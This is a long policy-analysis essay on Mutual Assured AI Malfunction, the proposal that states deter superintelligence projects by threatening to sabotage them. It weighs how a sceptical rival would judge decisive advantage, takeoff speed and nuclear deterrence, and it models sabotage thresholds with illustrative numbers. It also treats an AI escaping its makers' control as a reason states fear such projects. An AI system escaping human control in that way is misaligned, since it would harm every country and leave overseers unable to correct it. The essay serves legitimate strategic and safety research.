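# Sabotage-based deterrence of AGI projects when the rival doubts decisive advantage

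## Deterring a superintelligence project by threatening to sabotage it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers. States would refrain from bidding for dominance through artificial intelligence because they would expect rivals to sabotage any such project before completion. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without receiving a ruinous one in return.

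A superintelligence project is an attempt to build AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The racing power is the state behind the project. MAIM assumes that the racing power's rivals will see the project as a mortal danger, but a rival government might instead expect AI to improve over many years, as other technologies have, without the leader ever becoming unbeatable. Whether the threat of sabotage restrains anyone when the rival has these doubts depends on how the threat works.

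### From superintelligence to sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that a state that alone had such a system could develop missile defences, new drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. It puts more weight on pace. A state with superhuman scientists and engineers running in its datacentres could field one new weapon after another before anyone else caught up. A wide enough lead would be a decisive advantage, meaning that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist the state that held it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a strategic monopoly. Promises of restraint would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American assurance that it meant to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

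A system more capable than its makers might also escape their control, which would harm other countries as well as the one that built it. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project's failure as well as its success.

On this account, both dangers are greatest during an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design the next generation through fully autonomous research. Human researchers would no longer limit the pace, so a small lead could widen quickly. People would also have little chance to check what the systems were building.

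The remaining premise is that rivals can stop the project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax. A state could fix these weaknesses, but only slowly, and doing so would weaken its position in the race. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion".

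*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same situation under the name "Threat of Sabotage" and suggests that it may be the default, since states could resort to sabotage if they find it easy enough. The threat alone could lead governments to police themselves and avoid provocative projects.

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, which Delaney distinguishes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should work towards the United States and China raising their capabilities slowly together, under continued threat of sabotage. A rival's doubts bear on the prediction first, because a standoff has to form before governments can stabilise it.

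### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's possible responses on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and strikes on datacentres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The rival would start low, which gives the racing power a chance to back down and shows it that worse may follow. Hendrycks and Khoja see some value in this even if the racing power presses on, because it must then divert resources into protecting the project, and its refusal to negotiate shows others what it intends. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds a more practical reason to start low, because the rival may not know which measures work until it has tried them.

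The ladder mixes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act itself, such as sanctions that would leave an invader worse off even after a victory. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, since the racing power stands to lose the project, but wider hostilities are punishment. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, so a rival would end up relying on punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

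MAIM relies on an unusual kind of denial, because the denying state has to sabotage something in another country in peacetime. *doubting deterrence by denial*, an essay first published in the Oxford Emerging Threats Group Journal, gives disease surveillance and rapid countermeasures as its examples, which a state carries out at home and which injure nobody. A government can buy such measures as insurance against a danger it considers improbable. Sabotaging another country's project requires much more conviction that the danger is real, and more still with each step up the escalation ladder.

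### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate with another. Under MAIM, the rival acts preemptively, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also require less of MAIM than of MAD, because it only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a deterrent that they can verify.

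In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. There was a clear red line, a threshold that would bring a response if crossed. States could see an attack coming and knew who had launched it. Their own weapons would survive a first strike, and a counterattack would almost certainly get through. Nuclear weapons do not escape human control on their own. Both sides understood all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find MAIM deficient or uncertain on every condition.

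Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the standards of a retaliatory deterrent. A state that does not plan to retaliate needs no forces that survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can prove who carried it out. The reply works on those two points. The danger of losing control is also less a defect in MAIM than one of the motives behind it. But the rival still has to see the project, and its sabotage still has to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* centres on the first of these requirements. There must also be some threshold for sabotage, and MAIM's defenders propose the intelligence recursion. Shared understanding matters more than it did under MAD, because an officer who sees missiles on a radar screen knows that his country is under attack, while a government that looks at a foreign datacentre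 full of AI researchers needs a theory about the future to recognise a threat.

The vocabulary of attack raises the same issue. A preemptive attack responds to a blow the attacker thinks is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of preemption. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025), who sees a great deal of hype in this field, attributes to the MAIM proposal the idea that the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could open windows for a disarming preventive strike. Which word fits an act of sabotage depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and gradual if it takes years. A government that expects a decisive advantage within weeks would see sabotage as preemption,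 much like self-defence, while one that thinks such an advantage is years off, if it comes at all, would see the same act as a preventive attack on a competitor.

Delaney points out that takeoff can be too fast for MAIM, because the rival may notice too late, or too slow, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the process. That range covers both fast and gradual takeoff, so two governments could accept it and still disagree about how urgent the matter is.

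### Where belief enters

MAIM in its simplest form does not require a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation". But this still requires both sides to make a forecast. The rival has reason to run the risks of sabotage only if it believes that the project threatens it, and the racing power has reason to stop only if it believes that the rival sees the project this way.

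Those beliefs can differ. A racing power that wrongly thinks its rival is alarmed may abandon a project that nobody was going to attack. If it mistakes an alarmed rival for a sceptic, it will carry on and face sabotage it did not foresee, which means deterrence has failed even if the sabotage succeeds.

MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival's own belief about decisive advantage matters most to the condition of will, which is the resolve to carry out a threat despite the consequences for the state that made it. Those consequences could be very severe. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which by their account declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. To carry out a threat of sabotage, a government would have to fear the AI project more than it fears such retaliation.

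Delaney gives rough probabilities for the steps in this argument, with China as the rival and the United States as the racing power. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

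These figures are one analyst's guesses, but the structure is still useful because the second and third apply only if the first condition holds. If the chance that China expects disempowerment were 20% instead of 70%, the product would drop to about 7%, even if China's ability to do damage and American fear of war stayed the same. The calculation leaves out the possibility that China sabotages the project without expecting disempowerment.

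### Three separate doubts

A government can doubt that progress will be fast, that a lead will be decisive, or that anyone could lose control of an AI system. It can hold any one of these doubts without the others, and each affects its motive for sabotage differently.

If AI research accelerates, a lag of the same length leaves the trailing country further behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States as of 2025. If progress continues at a steady pace, a six-month lag will still equal six months of research. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lag would equal five years of research at the old pace. A power that doubts the acceleration expects to stay close behind, through its own work or by stealing the leader's models. In a comment below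 Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM grants most of this, saying that neither side would have as much incentive to sabotage the other if the gap were sure to stay small throughout.

Gradual progress could still leave a large gap between rivals, though. An advantage in computing hardware could keep helping the leader year after year, and Delaney notes that China's shortage of hardware might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. A country that doubts only that progress will be fast may therefore still come to fear a rival's lead, but it expects to have longer to decide whether to sabotage the rival's project.

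A government might expect recursive self-improvement to cause a very fast takeoff and still doubt that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, because it trusts its nuclear arsenal to keep it safe. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI at about human level across the board) leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Delaney gives one reason deterrence might survive. States can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads ready for use. A government persuaded by this would see a foreign superintelligence as a serious but not decisive disadvantage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that many military asymmetries are "costly but bearable", but they deny that a foreign superintelligence would be one of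 them.

A government that thinks no lead in AI could be decisive may still worry that a careless foreign laboratory will release an AI system nobody can stop, because that danger does not depend on who is ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats fear of a rival's advantage and fear of misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from its makers') as two motives for sabotage.

The two fears also call for different remedies. A state that fears falling behind can catch up or steal the leader's model. The commenter below Wildeford and Delaney's essay says such theft is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap. Theft doesn't help a state that fears loss of control, and it may create a second dangerous project. Such a state would have to hold back its own programme too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably agree to hold back its programme in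 exchange for an American slowdown.

A doubting power will probably do something about a rival's project despite its doubts. As Hendrycks and Khoja observe, intelligence agencies spy on rivals and military cyber commands prepare disruptions even when little is at stake. A sceptical government can easily do both, so the racing power can infer almost nothing from them about how far that government would escalate. It might go further and preempt, because even a small chance of subjugation or catastrophe seems too much to risk. It might tolerate the project, compete with it and live with the disadvantage. Or it might ignore the project as a commercial matter with no bearing on its survival. The racing power has reason to hold back only if it expects an attack, so the deterrent depends on which of these a government would choose while it was still unsure.

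## Arguments over whether a rival would see the project as a mortal threat

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a great power to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival. Wildeford and Delaney question this on two grounds. A lead in AI might never become decisive, and even if it were about to, the government that was behind might not realise it or be sure enough to risk a war.

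### Why a rival might stay calm

AI may improve without any sudden jump, in which case nobody pulls far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney think this describes 2022 to 2025 fairly well, when the United States led but capabilities advanced "at a digestible pace". A country that fell behind could steal the leader's model weights, the files that store what a model learned in training. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely get them if it tried, though advances in cyber defence might change this. A country that could neither keep up nor steal the weights would still have its nuclear weapons, which it could probably harden against cyberattacks and AI-enabled first strikes.

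A government needs only one of these to hold to feel safe. The racing power can guard its models better against theft, but this may make an attack more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes this as a dilemma for the United States, whose adversaries can keep pace if espionage works and may turn to military force if it fails.

Some experts offer reasons for confidence in nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Delaney doubts that even speculative weapons, such as miniature drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, would disable a whole arsenal. Lonergan cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may improve military deception and so help nuclear deterrence hold.

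A government that doubts superintelligence might still sabotage an AI project that it thought would expose its arsenal. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side staying vulnerable to the other. AI far short of superintelligence might upset that balance if it got good enough at finding missile launchers or submarines. LawAI expects countries to adopt high-risk strategies if AI threatens their ability to strike back.

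Wildeford and Delaney's second ground is that leaders would have to accept the theory of superintelligence with very high confidence, not just find it plausible, before they ordered an attack. Training AI is considered normal and legitimate today, while firing missiles at a datacentre is considered unacceptable, and a government would have to reverse that judgement first. Such confidence is hard to reach when a government's own programme is only a little behind. The same would apply to the US government if China were ahead. A project could therefore be heading for a decisive advantage and still finish undisturbed because its rival did not understand this.

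### Preparing to sabotage and deciding to

Hendrycks and Khoja think national security officials will see the danger. They point to the routine work of spies and cyber commands, and to the many American analysts who already know the arguments about superintelligence. They assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They add that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, and that a state cannot base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

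Routine preparation gives a government the means to carry out a threat but not the will, which MIRI treats as a separate condition. Armed forces hold plans for many attacks that they never carry out. Preparation does matter, because a government that already had access to a foreign datacentre's systems could act soon after changing its mind, while one that started from nothing might need months or years. But someone still has to order the attack, and the officers who prepare it do not have to answer for the war that might follow.

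MIRI asked in April 2025 why nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Governments may have been waiting for a recursion to begin, sabotaging projects secretly, or not taking the danger seriously. The absence of visible attacks fits all three explanations, but it suggests that having the means to sabotage projects was not enough to bring about an open confrontation.

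Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case when they treat Chinese analysts as competent. Delaney also expects China to follow American AI closely, helped partly by poor security at American projects. But predicting how a system will change the balance of power is harder than finding out what a laboratory has built, and he thinks China could misjudge the effect even if it knows what has been built. He also says influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could still be working on other designs when the United States builds superintelligence.

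The assumption that American and Chinese analysts think alike can also support the opposite conclusion. If American officials know these arguments and still do not treat foreign AI projects as a reason for war, Chinese officials may not either.

Statements from AI companies could also alarm a rival. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He has written of an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse. An official in Beijing or Moscow could take this as evidence of what the Americans want without believing they will get it. That would be a reason to watch the project closely, but to justify an attack, the official would also have to think the Americans might succeed.

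Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and they remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The comparison omits that governments learned what nuclear weapons could do from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the world watched "in awe and horror", as *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) puts it. For MAIM to work, officials would need to change their minds before anyone has shown what superintelligence can do, because sabotage after a demonstration might come too late.

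### How a short lag could become a large gap

The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay warns that a short lag can become a large gap in capability once progress speeds up. The commenter therefore counts a recursion as a bid for dominance, though other kinds of AI development might not be.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a government that expects gradual progress should still worry, because a decisive advantage could arise without any sudden jump. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution a lead of 30 years had probably been enough to overpower everyone else. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a soft takeoff, a lead of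 about four months to three years should have the same effect. Technology projects often have leads of that size, and a single company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can, especially if it only has to keep them for a few years.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks, and the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present position.

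Kokotajlo's model assumes that a project progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100, both keep everything secret, and both double their stock every year. After a year they have 400 and 200. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still one year behind. He compares this to two cars that accelerate one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind.

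The result changes if most new ideas are public. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas when the world discovers 100 a year, which gives it a one-year lead. If the world starts to discover 1,000 a year and the leader still has only 100 secret ideas, its lead shrinks to about five weeks. On Kokotajlo's assumptions, a tenfold acceleration also cuts the lead needed for dominance to a tenth, so this leader is no closer to dominance than before.

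The commenter's warning therefore holds only if the follower remains as far behind in time once progress accelerates. That would happen if the leader made most of its discoveries itself and kept them secret, but the lag would shrink if most of them came from public research or soon leaked. A rival has a sound reason for calm if it expects the leader's discoveries to spread, but expecting gradual progress is not enough.

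Kokotajlo still thinks a soft takeoff could lead to a decisive advantage. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he guesses that one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher often cited for the view that takeoff will be gradual. Christiano doubted that a company could gain such an advantage, but agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually "be able to win a war handily". MAIM is about major powers, so this concession matters more here than the disagreement about companies. One reader suggested that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does, which would make it easier for the leader to keep its secrets long enough to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether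 it would be enough.

Katzke and Futerman think a gradual route to dominance is less likely than a sudden one. The benefits of gradual progress would spread across borders, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies, and a country could stay competitive without being at the forefront. A similar point led Kokotajlo to change his mind. They also argue that the losing states would see the result coming and intervene long before the leader won. That argument depends on the rival recognising the danger and acting on it, so a racing power cannot rely on it if its rival is sceptical.

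Some rivals cannot expect to keep pace. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China, since Russia cannot otherwise compete. Russia could still feel protected by its nuclear weapons, but the argument that the gap will stay small applies less to Russia.

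### The Manhattan Trap without an alarmed rival

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman criticize the case for an American race to superintelligence by working out what else follows from the assumptions that make racing attractive. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states put their own survival first, behave more or less rationally and understand what superintelligence could do. If all this is true, a race invites attack by rivals. It also makes loss of control more likely, and even a successful project would concentrate power so much that American democracy might not survive.

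They say the United States could race without a serious risk of great-power war only if it hid its progress, if China expected to win, or if America's nuclear-armed adversaries had not "woken up" to superintelligence. They think the United States is unlikely to hide its progress, and China would expect to win only if the race were dangerously close. They dismiss the last possibility because the United States would have no reason to race if its adversaries weren't racing too.

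That answers somebody who wants to race only because China is racing, but not a government or company that wants superintelligence for profit, scientific progress or dominance. Such a government or company might see a rival that is not racing as a good reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman set these motives aside by assuming that states seek security rather than hegemony, but Wildeford and Delaney say the United States may not want to give up a potential bid for dominance. The United States might also race because it wrongly believes that China is doing so.

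If Beijing is not alarmed by an American AGI project, the risk of war falls, but the project could still escape control or concentrate power at home. These dangers are reasons for the United States to restrain itself, though they matter only if American leaders take them seriously. They don't make a threat of sabotage more believable.

A rival that doubts the project would bring decisive advantage would be less likely to attack it, but also less likely to sign an agreement to stop it. Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Mutual restraint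 is worth so much because it avoids disasters. A doubting power does not expect those disasters, so its leaders may see a joint halt as giving up useful technology for nothing.

### An informed sceptic

Katzke and Futerman assume that a well-informed state will accept that superintelligence could be decisive. Lonergan, who teaches at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, knows the argument and is not persuaded. She compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves other capabilities and is not itself a weapon. She cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces with planning and logistics but not to replace human judgement in war. On this view, a lead in AI research does not automatically become a military advantage, because armed forces first have to adopt the technology and learn to use it. She says proposals to deter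 the development of superintelligence assume that this will inevitably happen.

Lonergan also doubts that a government could make its threat clear. It would have to describe a system that does not yet exist and name reliable signs that a rival was about to reach a tipping point. A government that cannot do this will struggle to convince anyone that it would go to war over it. Wider belief in superintelligence would not necessarily help. Lonergan thinks that if everyone agreed it would bring an enormous strategic advantage, there might be no effective way to dissuade a state from pursuing it. She allows that credible threats to chips, energy supplies and datacentres might still influence a rival.

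Lonergan limits her discussion to AI as it stood in late 2025, though she thinks many of her points could apply to later systems. Her essay therefore leaves open how superintelligence would affect the military balance. The superhuman engineers that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind might do much of the work of integrating AI into armed forces, which electricity never did for itself. The essay is more useful for showing that a security specialist can know the case for MAIM and still find it unconvincing. A defence ministry that took this view would probably treat a foreign AI project as part of a long competition. However, one American scholar's view is weak evidence about opinion in Beijing.

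### Fear that the racing power will lose control

Governments that do not fear conquest can still fear an escaped AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would gravely worry even the racing power's allies. Delaney says a takeover by an American AI would be no better for China than American dominance, and he lists both among the reasons China might expect to be disempowered.

How much this fear adds depends on why a government doubts that anyone could gain a decisive advantage. A government that thinks AI will never be powerful enough to provide one has little reason to fear an escaped system either. Katzke and Futerman point out that the two dangers are closely connected. An AI that could overpower the armed forces of the great powers would be extremely dangerous if it escaped, and progress fast enough to produce one would leave little time to learn how to control it.

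A government that expects AI to become very powerful, but also expects to keep pace, has more to fear from an accident than from domination by a rival, because several countries would be running such systems. The same is true of a government that relies on its nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation can restrain leaders in Washington, but it would not deter an AI system that had escaped human control, because the system would have no cities to lose.

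Even a government with this fear may hold back from sabotage, hoping that the racing power will be careful because it would also suffer if its AI escaped. That hope could be misplaced. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, with human survival at stake, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. A rival that understood this reasoning would have grounds for alarm even if it trusted the Americans to estimate the risk honestly.

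Sabotage might also make an accident more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition pushes states to shift resources from research on control to making AI more capable. A project under attack would have even more reason to hurry and hide its work. A government that feared only an accident might do better to press for inspections or share its own safety research, and turn to sabotage only if the racing power refused.

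## When a doubting power would sabotage, wait or do nothing

A government that doubts its rival will gain a decisive advantage from AI usually still gives that outcome some probability. Whether that probability justifies sabotage depends on what the government would lose by attacking and how likely the attack is to work. A simple model relates these factors. Its numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

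### How much belief sabotage requires

Suppose the doubting power thinks there is a probability q that the project will give the racing power a decisive advantage, in which case the doubting power would lose D (100 units in this example). Otherwise, the racing power gains only a bearable lead, and the doubting power loses g (5 units). Sabotage does the doubting power k units of harm (20), including any retaliation and the risk of a wider war. It works with probability s (0.5), and then the doubting power avoids the entire loss of D or g.

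A doubting power that does nothing expects to lose qD + (1 − q)g. Sabotage removes a fraction s of that loss, so it pays when

s[qD + (1 − q)g] > k

With these numbers the condition becomes 0.5(95q + 5) > 20, which holds when q is above 35/95, or about 0.37. A believer that puts q at 0.8 expects to lose 81 units if it does nothing. Sabotage would reduce that loss by 40.5 units, about twice the 20 units it would lose by attacking. A doubter that puts q at 0.1 expects to lose 14.5 units, and sabotage would reduce that by only 7.25, so it holds back even though it thinks the project will probably hurt it somewhat.

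The threshold moves a good deal when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Threshold for q | Doubter at 0.1 | Believer at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.37 | Holds back | Attacks |
| Sabotage costs 5 | 0.05 | Attacks | Attacks |
| Sabotage costs 60 | None | Holds back | Holds back |
| Sabotage works a quarter of the time | 0.79 | Holds back | Attacks |
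| A decisive advantage costs 1,000 | 0.04 | Attacks | Attacks |
| A decisive advantage costs 60 | 0.64 | Holds back | Attacks |
| A bearable lead benefits the doubting power by 10 | 0.45 | Holds back | Attacks |

Even a sceptical government may try sabotage if it is cheap enough. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a government has little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, however small the chance of success, and that some ways of attacking AI projects are very cheap. But he adds that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. In the model, the threshold for sabotage depends on both its cost and its chance of success. Sabotage that costs only 2 units but works one time in ten has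 a threshold of 0.16, so the doubter at 0.1 would still hold back.

If sabotage works only a quarter of the time, even the believer, at 0.8, barely gains from it. Mueller describes three ways a racing power can discourage an attack. It can protect the project, which lowers s, or threaten retaliation, which raises k. It can also offer reassurance and rewards, so its rival has less to lose by leaving the project alone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours making the whole American AI industry more resilient.

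Retaliation in kind may not raise k by much for a government that is far behind, because it could accept the destruction of its own AI projects if the leader's were destroyed too. Mueller compares this to a losing chess player who might happily give up a rook for the opponent's queen. A doubting power that expects to keep pace has more to lose from such an exchange, which gives it another reason not to start one.

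The loss from a decisive advantage is the hardest number to set. A government that counted subjugation or extinction as a loss of 1,000 would attack at a probability of only 0.04. The political scientist James Fearon warns against this kind of reasoning in his chapter of the same collection. He says that if people may credit AGI with any ability the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to try to destroy all such work everywhere at once. But sabotage can also lead to disaster. If it carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as subjugation, that would add 50 units to its expected loss and raise the threshold for attacking to about 0.14. A doubting government that puts the probability at 0.1 would then hold back again.

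Fearon doubts that AGI will free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation, partly because a threatened state can adapt. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or release uncrewed submarines near the rival's ports. A government that prepared such measures would expect to lose less from a rival's superintelligence, which is why the threshold rises to 0.64 when D is 60. These preparations would be dangerous in themselves but would not disrupt the AI project, so a doubting power can feel very threatened and still do nothing that MAIM would count as a deterrent.

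A doubting power might even want the project to succeed. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States reach AGI first and copy the results, expecting to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then destroy research that China hoped to steal.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) lists four variables that affect the risk of preventive war. The model above includes three of them, which are the size of the shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack and its cost. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. A government that expects to fight its rival will bear some of the costs whether or not it sabotages the project. If it would bear half of the 20 units of cost either way, the threshold falls to 0.16.

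A doubting power might sabotage an AGI project during a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. The threat of such sabotage would do little to deter the racing power, because it could not avoid the sabotage by slowing its AI research.

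### What waiting is worth

A doubting power that is not ready to attack can watch the project and attack later. Suppose that if a decisive advantage is coming, the doubting power has a 0.6 chance of receiving a clear warning before it is too late. An attack at that point succeeds with probability 0.4, compared with 0.5 for an immediate attack, because the racing power has had time to protect the project. If only a bearable lead is coming, the doubting power receives no warning and avoids the losses it would suffer by attacking.

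Compared with never attacking, waiting gains the doubting power q × 0.6 × (0.4 × 100 − 20), or 12q, and attacking now gains it 47.5q − 17.5. Attacking now is better than waiting only when q is above 17.5/35.5, or about 0.49. If q is 0.4, attacking now gains the government 1.5 units and waiting gains it 4.8, so it would rather attack now than never but would prefer to wait.

Waiting carries no penalty in this version, so every government that gives a decisive advantage any chance prefers it to ignoring the project. If watching the project and keeping saboteurs ready lowers a government's payoff by 2 units, a government that puts the probability of a decisive advantage below about 0.17 does nothing. It waits if its estimate is between about 0.17 and 0.44, and attacks if its estimate is higher. The doubter at 0.1 would ignore the project, though watching one more programme may take little extra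 effort for intelligence agencies that already watch a rival for other reasons.

The better the warning a doubting power expects, the less reason it has to attack early. If it were sure to be warned and could attack just as effectively afterwards, attacking now would not be the better choice at any value of q. If a recursion leaves as much time for sabotage as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, even a convinced government could wait and still attack in time. Waiting need not weaken the deterrent, provided the racing power expects an attack eventually, but it makes an alarmed government harder to tell from a sceptical one in the meantime.

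Waiting is less valuable if sabotage will be harder later. When the later attack works only one time in five, its expected benefit equals its cost and the threshold returns to 0.37. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI might improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage less and less feasible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes today's projects as easy to see and disrupt because training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. A racing power that protects its datacentres may therefore provoke a half-convinced rival to attack while it still can. The doubter at 0.1 would still not attack, because the cost of an immediate attack remains far greater than its expected benefit.

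Gradual progress gives the doubting power more time, but may also make warnings less clear. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with some fields far ahead of others. No single moment would then stand out as the time to strike. If the chance of a clear warning is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the threshold for attacking now is 0.40.

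These thresholds create a dilemma for anyone who wants to inform governments about AI, which the newsletter Import AI (2025) calls a trap. Policymakers need to know how much powerful AI could change the world, but leaders who believe this may be more likely to launch a preventive attack. In the model, raising a government's credence from 0.1 to 0.5 is enough to make it attack instead of standing by. Supporters of MAIM think this shift makes the threat credible, but Mueller considers it a danger and advises the leading power not to oversell AGI's military potential.

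### What the racing power has to fear

Suppose the project is worth V = 100 units to the racing power if nobody disturbs it. If sabotage stops the project, the racing power loses the C = 30 units it has already invested. Any attack also brings a punishment P, whether or not the sabotage works. Holding back has a payoff of zero.

If the racing power is certain that an attack will come, it expects to finish the project half the time and lose 30 units the other half. That is worth 35 on average, so the punishment must exceed 35 to deter it. If the chance of an attack is only 0.1, racing is worth 93.5 − 0.1P, and the punishment must exceed 935. For any chance of attack a, the condition is

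P > V/a − s(V + C)

The punishment needed is 135 when a is 0.5 and 335 when a is 0.25. A power's doubts therefore weaken the deterrent in two ways. They make an attack less likely, so the threatened punishment has to be much larger, and they make the government less willing to carry out a large punishment. The government would have to threaten a punishment of 935 units, more than nine times the value of the project, when it is unwilling to give up even 20 units to sabotage the project.

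Without any punishment, the racing power holds back only if the chance of being both attacked and stopped exceeds 100/130, or 77%. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, raised a version of this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja quote its argument that a state which halts its AI development gives up essentially what an attack would take from it, the programme. In the model, this means C is close to zero. If C is exactly zero, the racing power loses nothing by trying, even if it is certain to fail.

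David Abecassis makes a similar argument in MIRI's analysis of MAIM. He expects sabotage to cause only a delay because developers monitor training runs closely and can return to an earlier version if someone interferes. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If successful sabotage only delays the project and leaves it worth 80 units instead of 100, racing is worth 90 on average even when attack is certain, so the punishment must exceed 90 to deter it.

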